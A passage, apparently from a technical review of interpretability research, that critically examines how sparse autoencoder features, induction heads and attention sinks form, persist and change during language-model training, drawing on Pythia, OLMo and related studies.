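The early ranking may also last because training changes many of the features' directions only slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B and found that most decoder directions were still close to their random starting directions after 5% of training. By then the SAE already captured 80% of the variation in the activity, compared with 86% at the end. They suggest that SAEs may capture most of the variation through small adjustments to nearly random directions.

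In one test, SAEs were trained with each decoder direction kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for the restricted SAE and 90% for an ordinary one. Features can therefore look interpretable even if their directions stay close to their random starting points.

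Yang's decoder directions barely changed either. After matching, the average cosine similarity between the randomly initialized SAE and the finished one was 0.895. Yang attributes this partly to the large number of features, which gives every direction many possible matches. But the best match among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.12, so most directions must have stayed close to where they began.

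This suggests an explanation in which each random direction lies slightly closer to some properties of the text than to others, and the encoder, the part of the SAE that decides when a feature is active, gradually learns to use that direction for one of them. Early purity would then predict final purity because both depend on a direction that hardly moves. This explanation doesn't require a symmetric group to split.

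The correlation of 0.03 at step 46 counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since the starting directions were already in place and purity predicted almost nothing. But purity measures when a feature fires, and the encoder had hardly begun to learn by then, so the outcome could still depend on the starting directions in a way that purity doesn't reveal. Training several SAEs from the same random start, with different orders of examples, would show how much of the final ranking the start determines.

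### The crossing in networks that generalise late

The theory also serves as a warning signal. Yang compares β with β_c during training and takes the moment β exceeds β_c as a sign that the network can now form distinct classes. The most detailed test uses grokking, the delayed generalisation seen earlier in modular addition. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1.0.

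Over three seeds, β crossed β_c at about step 37. The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 250, but accuracy on new pairs passed 50% only at about step 8,900. Yang accounts for the wait with an equation for the separation ε between classes:

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise

Just after the crossing, ε is tiny, so it can go unnoticed for a long time even though the symmetric state is unstable. In one run, β was about nine times β_c by step 100, which Yang regards as a forecast of generalisation more than 8,000 steps ahead.

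However, the crossing happened in all 15 runs, between steps 34 and 60. Three of these runs had no weight decay and had not generalised when they ended at step 50,000. Those three also finished with a higher ratio of β to β_c than any run that generalised.

A probe that starts with a low β will cross β_c as it fits any data that vary more in one direction than in others, whether or not the network has learned anything useful. While the prototypes sit together at the mean, the β that fits the data best is one divided by the average variance over all directions. The average variance is never larger than the maximum, so this β is never below β_c. In the example with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the best β is 0.5, twice the critical value.

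The starting value of β also matters. Yang deliberately starts it low, at about 0.08, but on the raw activity of Pythia-160M this was already above the critical value, β_c, so there was no crossing to observe. In an image network with random weights, β was about 50 times β_c before training began.

Weight decay, by contrast, had a clear effect on when the network generalised:

| Weight decay | Average step at which the network generalised |
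|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | not within 50,000 steps |

Yang's fitted curve implies that halving the weight decay makes the wait about 2.3 times longer. This forecast is based on the weight decay, which researchers choose before training, rather than on the probe. The runs without weight decay were too short to show that those networks would never generalise. Judging by the averages, networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 would also have looked like failures at step 50,000.

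The equation by itself also doesn't explain a permanent wait, because ε can grow without weight decay whenever β exceeds β_c. Yang adds a pull towards the memorised solution, which weight decay has to overcome. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a more mundane explanation. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the network's scores for its answers become so extreme that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic prevent further learning. Changing the training method to avoid this made networks generalise quickly, without the long period of memorisation.

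Yang also tried the ratio as a monitor for image networks that learn without labels. Two changes to the training method each moved the ratio away from its value in a normal run by epoch 2, about eight epochs before the network's ability to group similar images differed noticeably. One change lowered the final accuracy of the groups from about 55% to 25%, but the other raised it to 70%, so a shift in the ratio did not indicate whether a change was harmful. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the detection thresholds after seeing the results.

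Other researchers use different measurements to look for signs that generalisation is approaching. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the overall size of the weights, a popular indicator, usually falls only during or after the transition, and instead measures how cleanly a network's internal activity separates the classes. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares runs that generalise with runs without weight decay, and with artificial training paths whose steps have the same lengths but random directions. Yang's crossing would fail the first comparison, because it comes at about step 36 without weight decay and at about step 37 in the runs that generalise.

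## The life of a language model's features from first appearance to the end of training

Yang's language model stayed frozen while the SAE trained on it. When the language model is also training, its activity changes from one checkpoint to the next, and the SAE or crosscoder must account for those changes. Four groups have followed features across checkpoints, mostly in Pythia models. They agree fairly well on when features appear, but not on how many last.

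### Before and after step 1,000

An untrained language model already has features. It gives each token in its vocabulary a random list of numbers, and the layers add to this list instead of replacing it, so every "century" in a text produces similar activity. Xu and colleagues, who developed SAE-Track, call a feature token-level if it responds to a single token and concept-level if it responds to tokens with related meanings, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". On untrained models, their SAEs found mostly token-level features and noise.

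Xu and colleagues then read the examples that most strongly activated each of 256 randomly chosen features of Pythia 410M at successive checkpoints. Some features responded to the same token throughout. Others began as noise and later responded to one token or concept, and a third group shifted from one token to something else. Most concept-level features formed gradually, as the model came to produce similar activity for related words.

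Ge and colleagues used crosscoders to date the formation of features more precisely. Features present at random initialization weaken sharply around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. Most other features begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some form abruptly and others slowly, and they peak at various later times. In the lowest two layers of Pythia-160M, however, most features date from initialization.

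The model's loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these new features exist. Ge and colleagues compared the model's early predictions with how often each token occurs and how often it follows each other token. The predictions quickly came close to both sets of statistics, and the loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that uses only these statistics. The model therefore seems to learn these statistics first and most of its features afterwards. The turning point also appeared in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

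### Counting births and deaths

Stecher and colleagues compared Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at random initialization and at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, using four layers of each model. They report that the number of new features per step fell about 40-fold in roughly the first 1% of training, and another 10-fold over the rest.

Part of this fall may come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The published counts weight each new feature by the number of sample tokens it responds to. In Pythia-410M, the weighted count fell from 1.41 million in the first 1,000 steps to 287,000 in the next 9,000, a factor of 4.9. Because the second interval is nine times as long, the count per step fell by a factor of 44.

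Dividing the number of feature births by the number of steps between checkpoints gives the correct rate if all the births are real. But separately trained SAEs also produce false births, however few steps separate the checkpoints. Dividing these by a longer interval gives a lower rate even if nothing in the model has changed. Long intervals also miss features that appear and vanish between two checkpoints. An early burst of births is still likely, since Ge and colleagues had 11 checkpoints before step 1,000 and also saw a major change around that step.

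The total number of features doesn't show the burst. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as active if it responds to at least 0.5% of the sample tokens. By that rule, the four layers of Pythia-160M have 3,327 active features at random initialization, 3,198 at step 1,000 and 2,408 at the end of training. The rule excludes rarer features, such as one for something that occurs once in a thousand tokens.

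The largest wave of feature deaths came late in training, in layer 11, the top layer of Pythia-160M. The number of active features there fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. By then, the layer's activity had narrowed from the equivalent of 84 directions to 28, and by the end of training it had narrowed to 13.

By the end of training, the SAE could no longer describe the layer's activity, and replacing that activity with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing it with an average. With ten times as much training, the SAE had 38 active features instead of 37, and its reconstruction was about as harmful as the average. Although the SAE had lost these features, there is no sign that the model had lost the corresponding abilities.

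### How many features last

Stecher and colleagues found 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M, of which 37 (73%) were already present at step 1,000. In Pythia-410M they found 49, of which 29 (59%) were present at that step. Pythia-160M's loss at step 1,000 was still above 5, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. They conclude that the model forms a "scaffold" of features long before it can predict text well. In Pythia-160M, over a third of the persistent features were already weakly active before training, when its weights were random.

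The definition of a persistent feature guarantees part of this result. A lineage is an unbroken chain of matches, so a feature can be present at four of the six later checkpoints only if it has appeared by step 40,000. Stecher and colleagues argue that stricter definitions strengthen their finding, because 86% of the features present at five or more checkpoints were there at step 1,000, as were 100% of those present at all six. But the 100% is true by definition, since step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints. All three percentages count the same 37 features, and only the total they are divided by changes, falling from 51 to 43 to 37 as the definition gets stricter.

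Step 1,000 also has an advantage as the first checkpoint after the random start, because every feature active there is a candidate, while later checkpoints can add only new ones.

Broad features survived far more often than narrow ones. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features at step 1,000 by how widely their activity was spread over the sample tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

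The matching itself could produce these gaps. A feature must be matched five times in a row to last from step 1,000 to the end of training. If the chance of success is the same each time, 43% survival corresponds to 84% per match, and 0.6% survival to 36%. A moderate difference between broad and narrow features in how easily SAEs find them again would therefore produce the whole 72-fold gap. Such a difference is plausible because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that differ between SAEs trained with different seeds mostly respond to rare surface details.

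Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and early, broad features always made up at least 70% of them. But if narrow features are harder to match, that will be true with every seed. A better check would be to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and compare the match rates of broad and narrow features.

The survival rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of persistent features. A quarter of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 is about 800, and 43% of those is about 340. All 340 should count as persistent, but only 37 features present at step 1,000 do. Stecher and colleagues may have applied a further condition, since they describe some persistent features as also being "root-level", meaning that their firing patterns contain those of at least ten other features. If persistent features had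 to be root-level, breadth was part of the definition.

Ge and colleagues found that features persist much longer. Most of the features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Because 11 of these checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end can be present at only 66% of them. Most features therefore lasted nearly as long as they could.

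Much of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. A crosscoder can't lose a feature through a failed match, while separate SAEs have to find it again at every checkpoint. The crosscoder therefore probably overstates how long features persist, and the separate SAEs probably understate it.

### Predicting which features will last

The AUC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M comes from a logistic regression on six properties of each feature's firing pattern at step 1,000. The same method gives 0.83 for Pythia-410M. Further down the Pythia-160M ranking, precision falls towards the 1.2% that a random pick would give:

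| Candidates taken from the top of the ranking | Persistent features among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |
| all 3,198 | 37 | 1.2% |

The list of 370 contains 12% of the candidates and 46% of the persistent features. It could help someone choose which features to watch, but it omits more than half of those that persisted, as well as the 14 that appeared only after step 1,000.

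The prediction depends mostly on breadth. The two properties with the largest weights are how widely a feature's activity is spread over the tokens and how many other features' firing patterns it contains. The first alone provides most of the accuracy, so the predictor is close to a simple rule that features responding to many tokens will last. This rule would do better than chance even if narrow features survived and only seemed to die because they are harder to match.

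Stecher and colleagues also tested whether the predictor works on a layer left out of the fitting, and report AUCs between 0.74 and 0.79. They report 0.76 for layer 11 of Pythia-160M, but that layer has no persistent features, so an AUC for predicting them cannot be calculated. Either this test used a different target or the figure is a mistake.

Predicting an outcome that doesn't depend on matching would be more convincing. For example, researchers could use firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict how much removing a feature at the end of training harms the model. They could also compare only equally broad features to find out whether anything besides breadth predicts the outcome.

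### What the persistent features do

Ablation measures a feature's importance separately from its persistence. Stecher and colleagues removed three groups of about 50 features each from the finished models. The first group contained the persistent features. The second contained non-persistent features from the same layers and the same level of the containment hierarchy. The third was matched for layer and breadth and contained features from the bottom of the hierarchy, where a feature's firing pattern contains no other feature's.

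The increase in loss is measured in nats. An increase of 0.90 nats means that the probability of the correct token typically falls to about 41% of its previous value.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent, same level | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom-level, matched for breadth | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

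The clearest evidence is from Pythia-410M, where removing the persistent features harmed performance nearly four times as much as removing non-persistent ones from the same level. This difference recurred in two repetitions with other seeds. In Pythia-160M the difference is in the same direction, but the intervals overlap.

The bottom-level features don't show a consistent pattern. Stecher and colleagues emphasise that removing the persistent features of Pythia-160M harms the model about 91 times as much as removing the bottom-level ones, but this ratio has little meaning because the harm from removing the bottom-level features is indistinguishable from zero. In Pythia-410M the ratio is only 2.2, and removing the bottom-level features does more harm than removing the non-persistent ones from the higher level.

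Removing the persistent features of Pythia-160M increases its loss, but the features with recognisable meanings account for almost none of the increase. A language model labelled each of the 51 persistent features from the eight tokens that activated it most strongly, and rated its confidence in the label. The 32 features labelled with high or medium confidence included ones for word endings, modal verbs, legal boilerplate and words that open a sentence, such as "However". Removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats. The other 19 mostly responded to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, markers for unreadable text, and pieces of web-page code. Removing these raised the loss by 0.91 nats, about as much as removing all 51.

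Stecher and colleagues say that their result does not depend on these fragment features. That may be true of persistence, but not of importance, because almost no measured effect remains when they are excluded. The estimate for the 19 features is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Eight examples may not be enough to show a feature's main function if it is active on many ordinary tokens. The 32 recognisable features could still matter if other features can compensate for their removal.

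Stecher and colleagues also propose that later features develop around the persistent ones. They link two features in different layers when most of the tokens that activate the narrower feature also activate the broader one. In Pythia-160M, the share of active features linked to a persistent feature, directly or through other features, rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training.

About half of this rise happened between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when layer 11 lost most of its active features. In that period the number of linked features hardly changed, from 1,396 to 1,415, but the total fell from 3,115 to 2,295. The overlap in tokens also doesn't show that one feature helped another to form.

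### Firing patterns settle before directions

At step 1,000, the persistent features' firing patterns already correlate strongly with their final ones, but their decoder directions are almost unrelated to the final directions. The directions approach their final values over the rest of training.

To test whether the change in direction matters, Stecher and colleagues gave the persistent features their decoder directions from step 1,000 and left everything else as it was in the finished model. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features did. The finished model evidently couldn't use the old directions. Restoring the old encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats.

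Some of the mismatch at step 1,000 may come from the separate SAEs' random initializations. But random initialization would affect every checkpoint, and the directions at later checkpoints were closer to the final ones, so the language model's own directions probably changed too.

SAE-Track provides stronger evidence because each SAE starts from the previous one's directions, which should make the directions look more stable than they are. Xu and colleagues still found that most directions moved a long way during training, and that many kept moving after their features' meanings had settled.

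Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. After that the directions rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those just after the turn. This may be why Stecher and colleagues found almost no resemblance at step 1,000. Their first checkpoint after the random start falls at the turn, and the next is 9,000 steps later.

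*Learning to Read Out* reports a related failure in the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activity into scores for each token. An SAE trained on the finished matrix described it well but failed to describe the matrix at early checkpoints. If the model's features behave similarly, a monitor that looks for one fixed direction would need regular retraining, even if the feature it tracks always responds to the same text.

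### From single words to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues looked for the features that help Pythia 1B make verbs agree with their subjects. Its accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level. The numbers in this table are each feature's share of its total effect at three checkpoints:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
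|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The features that matter at an early checkpoint, at about step 500, mostly detect particular words or endings, while those that matter at a later one, at about step 2,000, more often detect grammatical categories. The two checkpoints lie on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Features also continued to change after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy did not, so a behavioural test would have missed this second change.

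Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features of Pythia-160M from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme found in many contexts. More complex features tended to peak later in training, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Particular types of features appeared in a clearer order in Pythia-6.9B. Features that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most features for repeated phrases and for particular contexts appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

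The features that contribute most to a task can also change during training. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, came later, and three of these each contributed the most at different points in training. Removing a few dozen features disrupted subject-verb agreement at any checkpoint where the model had learned it.

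The features of BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, also became more general during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared the model after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. At 6 billion, several important features worked in only one language, such as one that detected main verbs in English. By 341 billion, the ten most important features for agreement overlapped much more between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

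Bayazit and colleagues describe this as features for single languages merging into shared ones. A crosscoder can't show a merger directly because its features have fixed firing patterns. It can only show single-language features losing influence while shared ones gain it. Not every shared feature came late. The effect of one feature for relative pronouns, such as "that" in English and "que" in Spanish, was split almost evenly among the three checkpoints. Overlap between the four European languages dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens before rising.

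The number of features that seem to replace one another also depends partly on the size of the crosscoder, which researchers choose. Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long passages of repeated text, each present in a different period of training. They then searched for similar features in crosscoders with between 6,144 and 98,304 features. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, there was almost always exactly one such feature, but the larger crosscoders divided the history among more of them. A small crosscoder would therefore show one long-lived feature where a large one shows several that appear and disappear. The firing patterns did differ slightly between periods, so the divisions aren't arbitrary.

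Information can also be present in a model's activity without the model using it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) criticises the assumption that a model acquires a concept when a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activity) gets better at detecting it. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) therefore tests directly what the model uses, by keeping only a sparse part of the activity at one layer and measuring whether this preserves the model's predictions. The checkpoints and layers at which a sparse part was enough differed across the seven language models tested.

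### Features that change layers

All these studies follow features within one layer at a time, or within a few layers separately. If a feature moves to another layer, a researcher who watches only the first layer will record it as having disappeared.

The most detailed study of such movement uses an image model. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer to classify photographs. The transformer divides each image into patches and treats them as tokens, and an extra token gathers information from the patches for the final classification. They trained SAEs on this extra token at every layer and at many points over 300 epochs.

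The researchers started from a feature at one layer and epoch, then looked for similar firing patterns at all the others. They tried both the original SAE and the best match in an SAE trained on the other layer, and kept the higher similarity. They took the feature's position at each epoch to be the average of the layers where the similarity was strong. They counted a feature as migrating if this position moved by more than one layer from the beginning to the end of its active life and the feature wasn't spread over many layers.

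Most of the migration happened early in training and was towards lower layers. Features from some layers and epochs moved down by an average of up to about 2.5 layers. No more than 4% of the features at any layer and epoch migrated upward. The upper layers settled first, even though they depend on the lower ones. Lower-layer features often lasted a long time but were less likely to stay in one place.

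Some movement is an edge effect, because a feature in the top layer can only move down. But this can't explain the largest downward shifts, which were among features from the lower layers. Järve and colleagues trained only one network on each of two datasets, and their thresholds for migration are a matter of judgement. The general pattern was similar in both networks, though the layers with the most migration differed.

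By contrast, the unit for "work" in the sparse language model of Takahashi and colleagues spread from the lower layers to nearly all of them. They identified it in layer 22 of 24, where increasing its activity made the model write more about work. This is one unit, chosen for its role in the trained model, so it doesn't show how common such spreading is.

The two results may differ because the information starts in different places. A language model has the word "work" in its input, so the lowest layer can respond to it, and later layers can learn to preserve or use that response. The extra token in the image network starts out the same for every photograph and has to collect information layer by layer. Early in training, it may take several layers to collect enough for a feature. As the lower layers improve, the same feature can form in an earlier layer.

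## Attention heads that gain, lose and change functions

An attention head can gain a function, lose it or switch to another, though unlike a feature it can't move to another layer. Induction heads are the best-studied case because researchers know which parts the mechanism needs and can test for it with random text.

### Why induction circuits form suddenly

At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key at every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's information the head copies. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each word is one token. An induction circuit predicts "Lovelace" in five steps:

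1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head in a lower layer attends to "Ada".
2. The same head copies "Ada" into the list of numbers for "Lovelace".
3. At the second "Ada", the induction head takes its query from "Ada" and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.
4. The query matches the key at "Lovelace", so the induction head attends there.
5. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the output, which makes it more likely as the next token.

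One layer isn't enough, because a head's attention to a token depends only on the information stored at that token and at the current one. Without step 2, nothing at "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave the first account of how these heads form, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text. Their loss at the 500th token of a text had been less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th, and this gap grew to about 0.4 nats. One-layer models showed neither change.

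To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the keys:

new key = s × (own key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes an experiment in which each attention key mixes a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion the model learns. When "Ada" appears again, a head can use these keys to find the token that followed it earlier, without help from a lower layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned it sooner. Part of the usual delay is therefore probably the time a model needs to form a previous-token head. In small models without neurons, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement from earlier text. For the largest models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads and this improvement appeared at about the same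 time, and each model was trained only once.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a matching task. The input is two images, each followed by an arbitrary label, then one of the images again, and the network has to output that image's label. For a long time it picked between the two labels at random, then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

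A jump like this can happen when several parts are useful only in combination. Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a × b × c, and the correct output is 1. The training signal for a is (1 − abc) × b × c. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the signal is about 0.01. If a were 0.1 but b and c were already 1, it would be 0.9. All three therefore grow very slowly at first, then faster as each one's growth strengthens the signal for the others.

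To find the parts of the real circuit, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the five steps at their correct form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. They did this with a single induction head:

| Fixed from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| nothing | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | much the same |
| the whole previous-token step | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
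| copying | a short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| the previous-token step and copying | almost smoothly |
| the previous-token step and matching | smoothly, with no plateau |

The circuit therefore has three parts: the previous-token step, matching and copying. Each develops more or less smoothly once the other two are in place. A missing part slows down the others, but the experiment doesn't show that any one of them must form first. The data determine which part causes the longest delay. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of image, and copying took longer when there were more labels.

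Other small models fit this account. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), heads in the first layer became previous-token heads and heads in the second became induction heads during the same drop in the loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes a small transformer with 19 trainable numbers, three of which make up the induction circuit. When only those three could change, the circuit formed slightly faster than when all 19 could, so the other 16 did not need to change for it to form.

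Singh and colleagues could also partly predict which head would become the strongest. They retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one of the second layer's eight heads switched on at a time. Every head could learn the task alone, and the one that learned it fastest, head 3, was also the first and strongest induction head when all eight trained together. The order of the others was less predictable, as head 1 came second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. As in the toy networks whose frequencies share weights, one head's progress seems to affect the others.

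### The early set and the final set

Xu tested how well early heads predict the final circuit in three language models. At eight to ten checkpoints of each, Xu scored every head for induction and counted those whose selectivity was at least 50:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the final circuit | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens by which two thirds of them had passed | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
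| The same, as a share of training | 2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Tokens by which all of them had passed | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |
| Jaccard overlap of the first and final sets | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Most of the final heads are therefore visible within the first 2% of training. The overlap between the early and final sets is still low because some early heads fade and new ones join. OLMoE's figures imply that five heads passed at its first public checkpoint and four at the end. Only two of the seven distinct heads passed both times, which gives an overlap of 0.29.

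OLMo has a similar overlap for a different reason. Its first set seems to have been a single head, which stayed in the set as two others joined. But the three heads that passed at 23 billion tokens did not include all of the final three, so another head must have passed for a time and then dropped out.

The choice of cutoff doesn't explain the turnover. With cutoffs from 30 to 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 in all three models. Some heads also changed too much for the cutoff to matter. In OLMoE, head 8 of layer 9 rose from 25 to 165, while the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

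One head's decline may be connected with another's rise. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined how the induction scores of all heads changed in experiments on the training data that promotes induction heads. Most heads' scores changed in the same direction in Pythia-14M, but in Pythia-160M some fell considerably while others rose.

Xu had only one training run of each model, so which heads faded was probably an accident of that run. Membership changed in all three models, which is better evidence than the history of any single head.

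### A warning that doesn't show which heads will last

Selectivity revealed nothing about head 4 of layer 4 in Pythia 1B at half a billion tokens, but its participation ratio (PR) had already risen sharply:

| Training tokens | PR | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 172 |
| 21 billion | 35.6 | 151 |
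| 300 billion | 28.3 | 182 |

Xu counts this as a 12-fold lead, since PR jumped at 0.54 billion tokens and selectivity passed 50 only at 6.3 billion. The real lead may be much smaller, because this series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found that the highest induction selectivity of any head was already 125. If that was the same head, the lead was about fourfold at most.

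All ten final induction heads in the three models had a raised PR by the time they passed the cutoff. Two of OLMoE's four heads had already passed the cutoff at the first public checkpoint, so nobody can tell whether their PR rose first.

A rise in PR doesn't show which function is developing. PR also rises before a head becomes an attention sink, and in the examples Xu plots, the lead is longer than for induction heads. It also doesn't show whether the function will last. In the induction heads that later faded, PR and selectivity rose and then fell together. Someone who noticed the jump at half a billion tokens could have concluded that head 4 was developing some function, but not that it would still be copying at the end.

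How useful the warning is depends on how many heads have an early jump in PR but never become induction heads. Xu does not report this number.

The signal is more specific in a small model. In one of the 51-million-parameter models in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, four heads in the lowest layer stood out by their PR. Removing them cut accuracy on the retrieval task from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer made no difference. But they stood out only around step 800, when the model was already learning the task, so PR identified the right heads, but not far in advance.

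A head's attention to its eventual target can fall before the head acquires its function. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a head in the finished Pythia-160M, where it puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of a word, back through training. The head gave that position 4.7% of its attention at step 512, 2.1% at step 1,000 and 0.9% at step 2,000. By step 3,000 the figure was 85%, whereas extrapolating from the first three checkpoints would have predicted a further decline.

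### What happened to the heads that faded

A head that no longer has the induction pattern may still contribute to copying. To test this, Xu removed heads when the circuit first formed and again at the end of training, and measured the change in accuracy at copying random tokens. As before, a negative z means more harm than removing random heads:

| Heads removed | Change when the circuit formed (points) | Change at the end (points) | z at the end |
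|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the three that faded, all now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia: the final circuit | not given | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: the three that faded | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE: head 1 of layer 6, now a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE: head 2 of layer 10, now a sink | not given | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE: those that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |

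A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of it, so at the second "Ada" it attends to the first. Xu concludes that a fading head's new role determines whether it still matters for copying. Heads that became duplicate-token heads continued to matter, while those that became attention sinks stopped mattering.

Four heads in two models support the first half of this conclusion. The evidence for the second half comes mainly from head 1 of layer 6. OLMoE's other new duplicate-token head, head 15 of layer 7, had been the strongest induction head early on, but Xu removed it only together with the other two. Removing all three caused a drop of 4.0 points, while removing the other two individually caused drops totaling 3.4 points. If the effects add up, head 15 accounts for only 0.6 points.

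Xu also found that head 15 of layer 3 in OLMoE was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never an induction head. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 points for removing random heads from the same layer. Duplicate-token heads can therefore matter for copying even though a test for the induction pattern misses them.

It is less clear how duplicate-token heads help with induction. Xu describes finding the earlier copy as a step in the induction mechanism, but the usual mechanism relies on a previous-token head instead. Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that uses duplicate-token heads. One head finds the earlier "Ada" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. This is possible because GPT-2 adds each token's position to the list of numbers representing that token. OLMoE's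 Llama-style design doesn't do this, so it would have to obtain the position some other way.

The changes in accuracy should also be compared with the model's accuracy before any heads are removed. The finished Pythia 1B copies correctly in only about 4% of these random texts and the finished OLMoE in about 5%, so removing heads at that stage can't lower accuracy by more than that. The 3.1 points lost by removing one head from the finished OLMoE are therefore about two thirds of its accuracy on this test. When the circuits formed, removing the early heads lowered accuracy by over 10 points, so accuracy must have been above 10% then.

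### Why attention sinks can stop mattering

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains how the first token can solve this problem. During training, the information that heads copy from the first token shrinks towards zero, so attention to it barely affects the output. The attention left for other tokens then works like a volume control:

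strength of output = 1 − (share of attention on the first token)

A head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token has only 5% of its full strength. Removing it then changes little.

Models seem to develop fewer attention sinks if they have another way to silence a head. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) provides experimental support from two versions of a model with the design of Pythia-410M. In the version without gates, attention to the first token rose sharply during training in the middle and upper layers. In the other, each head had a separate gate that could turn its output down, and attention to the first token stayed much lower throughout.

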